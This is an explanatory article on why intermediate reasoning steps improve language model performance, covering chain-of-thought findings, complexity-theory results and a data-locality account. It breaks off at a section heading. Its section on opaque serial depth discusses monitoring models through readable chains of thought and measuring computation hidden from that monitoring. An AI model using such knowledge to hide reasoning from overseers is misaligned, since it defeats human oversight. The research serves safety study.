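# Why generating intermediate reasoning steps improves language model performance

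## What intermediate steps are and what they were found to do

Intermediate steps are text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A model that gets a word problem wrong when it answers immediately will often get it right if it writes out the working first. Researchers and hobbyists established this between 2017 and 2022, mostly on school arithmetic, and developers have since trained their models to do it. Researchers still disagree about why it works, since the steps add no outside facts. The model writes them from the question and what it learned in training.

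### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to come next. It handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of documents by repeating one exercise billions of times. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and a model's weights stay fixed once training is over.

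Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. The network turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. Each layer revises the list at every position, using the lists at that position and the ones before it, and passes the results to the next layer. After the top layer, the list at the last position is used to compute the probabilities for the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

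A language model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) saw this as part of the reason the models of their day failed at long calculations, because a model with fixed layers cannot adjust the amount of work to the difficulty of the problem before it produces an output. OpenAI's Astra model may be an exception. According to a press report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), it was to use "recurrent depth", which usually means running some layers repeatedly within a pass.

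A forward pass produces one token. To write a sentence, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the network again on the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. For a question q and output tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product in which every factor depends on everything already written:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

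Each token the model writes adds one more forward pass. In later passes, each layer can use what the layer directly below it computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. Results from the top layers can therefore return to the bottom of the network only as written tokens.

### One problem, answered twice

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's answers to the same problem under two prompts, a prompt being the text that the model receives. The problem was to find how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Both prompts began with a solved problem about tennis balls. When the solved problem showed only its answer, the model answered 27. When the solved problem also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered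 9.

To answer directly, the network had to subtract, keep the result and add to it before writing the number. With intermediate steps, it had already written the result of the subtraction when it reached the addition. The pass that produced the final result had "3 + 6 =" in its input, so it only had to compute a one-digit sum.

### Early findings, 2017 to 2021

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five answer options and a rationale, a written explanation of the solution. They trained a network to produce the rationale first and then choose an option. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and barely more than that for standard networks. The standard networks also wrote rationales but, unlike the better system, could not carry out arithmetic operations as they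 wrote, so the gap does not measure the value of writing steps. However, Ling and colleagues reported that their learning method failed altogether without the rationales, because there were too many possible calculations to search through.

Hobbyists first noticed the effect in general-purpose models. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on gwern.net, dates the discovery to July 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. Some early users, who accessed GPT-3 through the text adventure game AI Dungeon, noticed that it failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them when the player got a fictional character to work through them in dialogue. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a related trick for summing a list, in which one copy of the model returned the first item and another kept the running total. The model still made mistakes on larger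 additions. A commenter warned that the human can do much of the work unnoticed in such demonstrations, but said the human had done only a little in this one.

*NN Inner Monologue* also offers a guess at why GPT-3 did not write steps unasked. People seldom show their working in the text that models learn to imitate, so a model that continues a question in the usual way goes straight to an answer.

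In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI made a more controlled comparison. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with solutions in ordinary language. It became the standard test for later work. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, which means they trained an existing model further on these problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution and 5.2% when it was trained to give only the final number. Calculator use may explain part of that gap, because the written solutions contained markers that called a calculator, and a model that writes no solution has little occasion to call one.

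### Scratchpads

Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the stages of a known calculation procedure before giving the result, using a fixed text format they called a scratchpad. They tested this on long addition and on evaluating polynomials of degree three or less, with each term on its own line. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomial problems, got 31.8% right when answering directly and 50.7% with a scratchpad. A larger model given only four examples in its prompt improved from 8.8% to 20.1%.

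Their hardest task was to predict what a Python program would output. The scratchpad listed each line of code as it ran, with the values of the variables at that point. On programs that people had written, the scratchpad at first lowered the score. After training on 374 programming tasks, the model solved 10.3% of test tasks directly and 5.1% with a scratchpad. Nye and colleagues then added to the training data about 17,000 programs that the model had generated, with their true traces from a Python interpreter. The scratchpad score rose to 17.3%, and the direct score fell to 5.1%. The model has to learn to write traces, and a few hundred tasks were not enough for that.

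### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei and colleagues did no training. They wrote eight solved word problems with the working in ordinary language, placed them in the prompt before the new question, and compared the results with those from a prompt that gave only the answers to the same problems. They called the working a chain of thought. Adding it raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of the largest GPT-3 model from 15.6% to 46.9%. On problems that need a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt.

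Small models got worse when they wrote out steps. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues describe the chains of such models as fluent but illogical. Simple arithmetic from *NN Inner Monologue* suggests why. If each step is correct with probability P, a chain of n steps is correct with probability Pⁿ. A five-step chain is therefore correct about 59% of the time when each step has a 90% chance of being correct, and about 95% of the time when each has a 99% chance. But a model with only 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned by Cobbe and colleagues, did much better with steps than without, so small models probably lacked practice at writing them.

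Wei and colleagues also tested three simpler explanations by changing the prompt. The first was that the steps help only because they produce an equation, so the examples showed only an equation. The second was that extra tokens help whatever they contain, so the model wrote a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. The third was that the worked examples merely help the model access relevant knowledge, so the reasoning came after the answer. The table gives the accuracy of the largest LaMDA model, in per cent. MAWPS is a collection of easier word problems. The last two columns cover two small puzzles, joining the last letters of two words and tracking whether a coin is still heads up.

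| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Equations helped on problems whose wording leads straight to one, as in many MAWPS problems, but not on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote an equation that took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, then evaluated it incorrectly. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it found 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

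The last row is the most informative because its prompts contained the same worked reasoning as the successful ones, so reading good examples cannot account for the gain. The model had to write its own steps before giving the answer.

The dots are weaker evidence because they may have given the model fewer forward passes than real steps would have. An equation has at most slightly more characters than a full explanation has words and figures, and sometimes far fewer. The model also had not been trained to use the dots, and later experiments with models trained on such filler tokens produced different results on some tasks.

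### "Let's think step by step"

Even the examples turned out to be unnecessary. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had already argued that examples in a GPT-3 prompt often serve to locate a task the model has already learned, and that a well-worded prompt without examples can work better. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. To get the final answer, they then gave the model the question and its own text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is".

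Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems. Eight examples that gave only the answers raised the same model's GSM8K accuracy to just 15.6%, while eight that included the working raised it to 48.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the model to write steps, and good demonstrations added less.

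Some of the gains in the paper are smaller than they look. On the coin puzzle, the score without intermediate steps was 12.8%, far below what guessing would give, but it rose to 53.8% when Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the answer. Adding the steps raised it further, to 87.8% with the same phrase, but much of the original gap came from the answer format. The GSM8K and MultiArith results hardly changed with the new phrase. On two sets of commonsense questions, the sentence brought no reliable gain.

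### Reasoning models

In 2022, users had to ask a model for intermediate steps. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to write them. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic check grades the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of text that led to correct answers more probable. No human needs to write the steps. Nye and colleagues had proposed something similar as future work in 2021, with a larger reward for shorter scratchpads.

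Models that learn in this way to write long chains of thought before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to become widely known, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The flagship models of late 2026 reason by default, so researchers who want to know what the steps contribute must deliberately make these models answer without them.

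### The puzzle

Both Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues had their models take the most probable token every time, apart from a few side experiments. Under that rule the steps follow entirely from the prompt and the weights. Anyone who had those two things already had, in principle, everything that the steps contain. In the notation of information theory, with the weights fixed,

I(correct answer; steps | prompt) = 0

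which means that for someone who knows the prompt, the steps carry no further information about the correct answer. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities does not change this, since the random draws have no connection with the answer. The eight worked examples in Wei and colleagues' prompts did bring in something from outside, namely human demonstrations of method. "Let's think step by step" brought in next to nothing, and accuracy on GSM8K nearly quadrupled.

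Information in this sense does not account for effort or skill. Two long numbers determine their product, but the product can still be hard to compute. Researchers have given four explanations of what intermediate steps let a model do that it could not do, or had not learned to do, without them. More than one may hold for the same task.

One explanation is that steps supply serial computation. Each new forward pass can start from a result that an earlier pass wrote down, so the model can carry out a longer chain of dependent operations than its layers allow in a single pass. Another is that training text tends to mention only closely related things together, and steps let a model join facts that it learned separately. A third, which Ling and colleagues gave in an early form, is that a network with the right weights might be able to compute the answer directly, but training finds weights for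 many small steps far more easily than for one large jump. The most sceptical explanation is that steps help mainly through their form, so their content need not be correct or cause the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) connects this position with the computer scientist Kambhampati, whose group wants researchers to stop describing these tokens as thinking.

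## The view that steps supply serial computation

On the serial view, a transformer that answers directly is strong at calculations that can be split into parts and done at the same time, but weak at those that must be done in sequence, and writing steps makes up for this weakness. Adding up a thousand receipts can be split, since ten people can each add a hundred and then combine their totals. Repeated squaring seems to be sequential. Suppose the task is to square a number, keep the remainder after division by some fixed large number, square that remainder, and go on a thousand times. Nobody can start the second squaring before finishing the first, so extra people are little help.

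Each layer of the model processes all positions at once, which suits work that can be done in parallel. But results can return to the first layer only as written tokens, so the longest chain of dependent operations in a single pass depends on the number of layers and hardly at all on the length of the prompt. Each token the model writes allows the chain to continue through all the layers again.

### Tracking five cups

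Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps the cups in two positions at a time.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 2 and 4 | E B D C A |

The order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 takes cup A to position 4, but the same two swaps in the opposite order take it to position 3.

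A model that writes the right-hand column as it goes needs very little computation per line. It copies the previous arrangement and swaps two letters, so the six-thousandth line is no harder than the sixth.

A model that answers directly has only the list of swaps in its input. If each layer applied one swap, a network with 60 layers could apply only 60 swaps. It could handle more if one layer merged neighbouring swaps in pairs, each pair into a single rearrangement, the next layer merged those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Sixteen rounds of merging would cover 65,536 swaps, but any fixed number of rounds still limits the length of the list. The theoretical question is whether some better method could handle lists of every length with the same number of layers.

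### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists approach this question by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that turns a string of zeros and ones into an output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work at once, so depth corresponds to the time a calculation takes with unlimited parallel processors. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits suit transformers better than the older classification of languages by grammars, because a transformer also works in parallel through a fixed number of stages.

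A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| AC0 | Those that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates take any number of inputs |
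| TC0 | The same, with MAJORITY gates as well |
| NC1 | Those that circuits of polynomial size can solve when gates take at most two inputs and depth grows as log n |
| L | Those that an ordinary program can solve with memory that grows as log n, enough for a fixed number of counters |
| P | Those that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time |

Each class contains the ones above it, given a technical condition on how the circuits are constructed. Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Most believe that TC0 is also smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that TC0 is smaller than P.

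Merging swaps in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, which places the cup problem in NC1. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) credits Barrington with proving in 1989 that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is NC1-complete, meaning that a very simple translation turns every other problem in NC1 into this one. So if constant-depth circuits could track five cups, they could solve every problem in NC1.

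Barrington's translation represents "false" by the rearrangement that leaves every cup in place, and "true" by one that moves all five cups round a loop. Suppose a is the loop 1→2→3→4→5→1, b is the loop 1→3→5→4→2→1, and a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ are the same loops run backwards. AND is computed by performing a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ in that order, omitting a and a⁻¹ if the first condition is false, and b and b⁻¹ if the second is. If either condition is false, the remaining moves cancel and every cup ends where it began. If both are true, the result is the loop 1→3→2→5→4→1, which can represent "true" at the next gate once the positions are relabelled. Adding the "true" loop run backwards at the end gives NOT.

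Each AND uses both of its inputs twice, so a circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of at most roughly 4ᵈ rearrangements. The depth of NC1 circuits grows only as log n, so the length of this sequence is polynomial in n. The method fails with four cups because, after a few levels, combinations of this kind leave every cup in place.

### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier result that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The result holds when numbers inside the network have at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the input length, which is enough to record a position in the text. Each layer mainly multiplies numbers and takes weighted averages over positions. Constant-depth circuits with MAJORITY gates can do this, and stacking a fixed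 number of layers keeps the depth constant. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no choice of weights lets a transformer track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass.

Real models use numbers of a fixed size, usually 16 or 32 bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, built this into their model of a transformer by rounding after every arithmetic operation. They proved that one pass can then solve only problems in AC0. The cup problem lies outside AC0, so the proof that a constant-precision transformer cannot solve it in one pass does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

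### How much the steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate steps on inputs of length n. They prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME and SPACE stand for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within roughly a given number of operations or amount of memory. A transformer can therefore match t operations of the machine with t written steps. It cannot solve any problem that is beyond a computer whose memory is about the size of the intermediate text.

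A logarithmic number of steps adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a model stays within L, and Li and colleagues show that at constant precision it stays within the smaller class AC0. If each token has k possible values, there are k^(c·log₂ n) texts of c·log₂ n tokens, which is polynomial in n, so a shallow circuit can examine them all in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written. It follows, again without any conjecture, that a constant-precision transformer needs more than logarithmically many steps to track five cups.

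With a number of steps proportional to the input length n, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed set of internal states. This is enough to track five cups, which requires an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. With about n² steps, a transformer can decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. With polynomially many steps, the problems it can solve are exactly those in P. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably impractical.

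Li and colleagues showed that with T steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, provided the length of the vector at each position grows as log n, where n is the input length. The circuit may be entirely different for each input length, so polynomially many steps cover slightly more than P.

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing steps lets transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic that they probably cannot solve directly. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. For example, to evaluate (2 + 3 × (4 + 1)) × 6 with remainders after division by 7, a model can do one operation at a time, writing (2 + 3 × 5) × 6, then (2 + 1) × 6, then 3 × 6, then 4. Written steps also suit dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in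 a table of answers to smaller problems. To find the fewest edits that turn one word into another, a program computes each entry from three neighbouring entries, which a model can look up if it has already written them down.

### How the proofs work

In the circuit result, the gates are numbered so that each comes after the gates that feed it, and the model writes each gate's output in that order as a single token, 0 or 1. At each step, the model looks up the relevant earlier values in its own text and applies AND, OR or NOT. The positional encodings specify how the gates are connected. Each step takes only a few layers, however deep the circuit is.

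Merrill and Sabharwal have the network imitate a Turing machine instead, which has a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each token the network writes records one operation of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The text never contains the whole tape, so to find the symbol now under the head, the network must compute the head's position and look up what the machine last wrote there.

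The head's position x is the sum of its moves so far. Attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different positions, computes averages and not sums, so after i steps the network has x/i. Averages from different steps have different denominators, which makes them hard to compare. The solution uses layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to unit length. The network forms the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i). After rescaling, i drops out, leaving a list φₓ that depends only on x. Multiplying the lists for two head positions q and k entry by entry and adding up the results gives

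φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise. If attention selects the highest score, it retrieves the earlier steps at which the head was on the same square.

This construction depends heavily on its assumptions. For squares 3 and 4 the score is 0.997. For squares 1,000 and 1,001 it differs from 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, too little for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The proof avoids this problem by letting precision grow with the length of the text and by using saturated attention, which gives all its weight to the top-scoring positions. Attention in real models spreads its weight more smoothly. The construction also needs a slightly generalized layer normalization and attention limited to positions before the current one. The proofs of upper limits on what transformers can do need none of these three architectural changes. The theorems are therefore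 stronger evidence of what a model cannot do in one pass than of what a real model could do with steps.

### One long chain or many short ones

If steps help by supplying serial computation, one long chain should succeed where many short ones fail, even when the short ones contain more text in total. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a graph, a set of points joined by links, that has two separate, identical parts. The model receives the list of links, a starting point and two possible targets, and must decide which target is in the same part as the starting point.

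A single chain of polynomial length provably solves the problem. Assuming that TC0 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length provably does little better than guessing. Each short chain lies within TC0, and a MAJORITY gate can count the votes, so the vote also stays within TC0.

For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues used a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point in a graph. When each part of the graph is a single path of L links, L − 1 lookups always give the answer, while (L − 2)/2 or fewer leave the chance of success at exactly one half. Taking a vote across these shorter chains does not help, because none of them contains any evidence about the answer. A harder graph has d junctions, each with a short branch of l links and a long branch of 2l. Slightly more than 2ld lookups nearly always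 succeed on this graph, but with slightly fewer than 1.5ld, the number of chains needed for a vote grows exponentially with d. These bounds do not depend on a complexity conjecture, but applying them to real chains of thought requires the plausible but unproven assumption that those chains explore a graph in this way.

Experiments gave some support. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a small transformer trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter open reasoning model from DeepSeek. Within a certain range, both models needed many more chains to make up for a small cut in chain length. When they trained transformers on the task with reinforcement learning, the chains gradually grew longer.

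### Opaque serial depth

The complexity theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives numbers for particular models. The three Google DeepMind researchers were concerned with safety. People can monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, and this is more reliable if long reasoning has to be written out.

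Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through something a person can read. To estimate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process of generating text as one large circuit and mark the tokens as readable. They break each operation into parts with at most two inputs, then find the longest path that does not cross a readable point. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n, since a circuit can add them in pairs. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the method gives upper bounds from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The formula for the largest is

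11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

These numbers count single additions and multiplications, which are far smaller than steps of reasoning in the everyday sense. Adding up 4,096 products, for instance, takes a depth of 12. The numbers are also upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. The measure captures the effect of changing the architecture well. For example, if a model fed its internal numbers back into itself in place of tokens, its opaque depth would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

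Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more strictly what counts as readable. For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers at each position and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, lists of 16,384 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 9,000. Doubling the size of the lists would add just 400, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

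Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and they found that depth has grown little in recent years. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write more. Reasoning has improved greatly over the same period, which indirectly supports the serial view. OpenAI's Astra may be a partial exception. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

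### How far the theorems reach

Most of the results at log precision depend on unproved separations. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. None of the theorems above uses that hypothesis, but the refutation is a reason to rely a little less on what experts widely believe. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of circuits that add and multiply instead of using logic gates. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this result does not yield the corresponding separation for logic circuits. Whether TC0 equals NC1 still appears to be open, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the theory results that OpenAI released in October, has no entry for it.

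A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would undermine only part of the argument. Some problems, such as deciding whether a set of simple if–then rules can all hold together, are P-complete, meaning they are the hardest in P. To show that a single pass cannot solve them, theorists need only assume that TC0 is smaller than P, which could be true even if TC0 equalled NC1. The constant-precision results would also still hold.

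The theorems also concern inputs of every length, while real models receive inputs of limited length. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, one layer was enough to learn parity, which means deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, although no transformer of constant depth and precision can do this at every length. Similarly, if a network can merge swaps in pairs, a few dozen layers are enough to solve the cup problem for any list that would fit in a prompt. The problem's membership in NC1 and not TC0 would then make no practical difference. Problems with no known shallow method, such as repeated squaring, are better evidence that real models have too little depth.

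*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that if single-pass transformers cannot multiply the hardest lists of permutations, they cannot do well on typical lists either, at least once the lists are long enough. The argument uses products g₁g₂…gₙ in a group of 60 elements, which correspond to the arrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can reach. Each gᵢ is replaced with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h₀ to hₙ are random elements of the group. Neighbouring h's cancel, so the product becomes h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂…gₙ)hₙ, and the original answer is easy to recover. The new list is completely random, whatever the original was. A network that was reliably better than chance on random lists could therefore solve any list by working on many randomized versions of it.

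The largest gap is between what a transformer's weights could compute and what training produces. Li and colleagues trained transformers on large amounts of artificial data for four tasks. Modular addition, which lies in TC0, was easy for shallow models without steps. The other three tasks were composing permutations, repeated squaring and working out the output of a circuit. Models that answered these directly needed great depth or failed, while models that wrote steps succeeded once they had a small minimum number of layers. The serial view predicts this pattern, but the experiment cannot separate a lack of depth from a failure to learn, because a network that fails to compose permutations may have had enough layers and not learned to combine them in pairs.

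Evidence from large models is similarly ambiguous. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4 did worse on problems whose calculations had more dependent stages. Either a shortage of serial depth or a small chance of error at every stage would produce this result.

The view is less convincing for school word problems, where researchers first measured large gains from chain-of-thought prompting. GSM8K problems take only two to eight operations, and large models have dozens of layers. Unless each operation needs many layers, a single pass should have enough layers for the whole calculation, so something other than a lack of serial depth must explain why writing it out helps so much.

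## The view that steps join facts learned separately

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit of intermediate steps to the training data rather than to a shortage of layers. Most documents deal with a few closely related things, so a model trained on them has many examples of how things that appear together are related, but almost no examples relating things that appear only in separate documents. When a question involves two things from separate documents, intermediate steps let the model connect them through something that appears with each.

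One example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities usually describe the climate, but a page on a country seldom describes the climate of its capital. A model trained on Wikipedia might still answer correctly without an intermediate step, but it is more likely to do so if it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, because its training text often mentions Paris together with its climate.

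Prystawski and colleagues call this property of the data locality, meaning that things that strongly influence each other often appear together, while other things do so less often. Unlike the serial view, their account can apply even when a single forward pass could compute the answer. If the training text had often mentioned France's capital together with an oceanic climate, the same network could have learned to answer directly.

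### A chain of three variables

Suppose A, B and C can each be 0 or 1, and A is equally likely to be either. A influences B, B influences C, and A has no other influence on C. The probabilities are

P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9 and P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.1

P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.8 and P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.1

To predict C from A, add up the two routes through B:

P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(C=1 | A=0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

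Since A is 1 half the time, C is 1 in (0.73 + 0.17) / 2 = 45% of all cases.

Suppose a learner sees many samples of A with B and many of B with C, but never A with C. It can estimate the four original probabilities and combine them through B to get 0.73. If it has to predict C directly from A, it has no examples to use, and a natural fallback is the overall rate of C, 0.45. Both methods use the same data, and Prystawski and colleagues call the difference in their error the reasoning gap.

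### Bayes nets and three ways to estimate

A Bayes net extends this chain to many variables. Arrows connect the variables without forming loops, and a variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

A set of variables d-separates two others if, according to the diagram, someone who knows the values in the set can learn nothing more about one of the two from the other. In the chain above, B d-separates A from C. A common cause of two variables also d-separates them if nothing else connects them. Knowing a common effect, however, can make two unrelated variables informative about each other. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but both can set off an alarm, so once it has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. A d-separating set therefore has to block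 every path between the two variables without opening a new one.

Prystawski and colleagues compare three ways of using a trained model to estimate the probability of a target variable, given the value of one observed variable. In direct prediction, they give the model the observed value and read off the probability it assigns to the target. In scaffolded generation, they choose a d-separating set of intermediate variables, and the model writes a value for each in turn before they read off the target's probability. In free generation, the model also chooses which variables to write, and continues until it names the target.

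The model samples the intermediate values from its predicted probabilities, so Prystawski and colleagues average over ten runs. In the three-variable chain, a single run gives an estimate of 0.8 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. The expected squared error is 0.044 for one run and 0.0044 for the average of ten, compared with 0.078 for the overall rate. In their experiments, however, one or two runs did worse than direct prediction, and more than three did better. A model usually writes only one chain, so the benefit should be most reliable when the intermediate step is nearly certain, as with the capital of France.

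### The theorem and what it assumes

Theorem 3.1 concerns a chain of variables Y₁ → Y₂ → … → Y_N, each with k possible values. The training data contain only neighbouring pairs. The learner, q, is whatever probability distribution minimizes

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

H(p, q) is the usual training loss, the average of −log q over samples from the training distribution p. H(u, q) is the same loss on sequences drawn uniformly from all possible ones. According to the theorem, scaffolded generation has a smaller squared bias than direct prediction for any two variables that are not neighbours, where bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true probability.

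The proof starts from the fact that a learner that minimizes the sum of two such losses ends up with a weighted average of the two distributions. For neighbours, it mixes the true conditional probability with the uniform value 1/k. Other pairs occur only in the noise, so its direct estimate for them is exactly 1/k. Chaining the neighbours' estimates gives

w × P(Yᵢ | Yⱼ) + (1 − w) × 1/k

where w lies between 0 and 1. The distance of this from the truth is (1 − w) times the distance of the direct estimate, so it is smaller unless the true probability happens to be 1/k, when both are zero.

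The proof also requires that, for each value of the later variable, the conditional probabilities add up to 1 over the values of the earlier one. The three-variable example does not meet this condition, since 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Without it, a direct guess of 1/k can be exactly right by luck while the chained estimate is slightly off. Prystawski and colleagues note that they could relax the condition if the learner fell back on each variable's overall rate instead of 1/k.

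The result depends mostly on the noise term. Ordinary training minimizes H(p, q) alone, and a pair that never occurs contributes nothing to that loss, so a learner could directly answer 0.73, 0.5 or 0.02 for an unseen pair without changing the loss. Adding H(u, q) makes 1/k the only optimal answer, which amounts to assuming that the learner does not generalize to unseen pairs. In a chain of 100 variables that are each 0 or 1 equally often, the noise has a weight of only about 1% in the estimates for neighbours, but it completely determines the estimates for all other pairs. The theorem therefore shows that steps help a learner that cannot generalize to unseen pairs, but it does not show whether transformers are such learners.

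Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, replace this assumption with an analysis of training. They study a one-layer transformer that learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate three-token sentences. Its predictions depend on a table with one row of weights for each possible first token. Training on "A → B" raises the entry for B in A's row, and training on "B → C" raises the entry for C in B's row, but nothing raises the entry for C in A's row. The model therefore learns both links almost perfectly, but its probability of going directly from A to C never rises above chance. If it writes B first, it can then use B's row to predict C.

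A one-layer network has little capacity to look up B and then C in one pass, so this theorem does not rule out having too few layers as the cause. Zhu and colleagues report that experiments with deeper transformers were consistent with the theorem.

### The Bayes-net experiments

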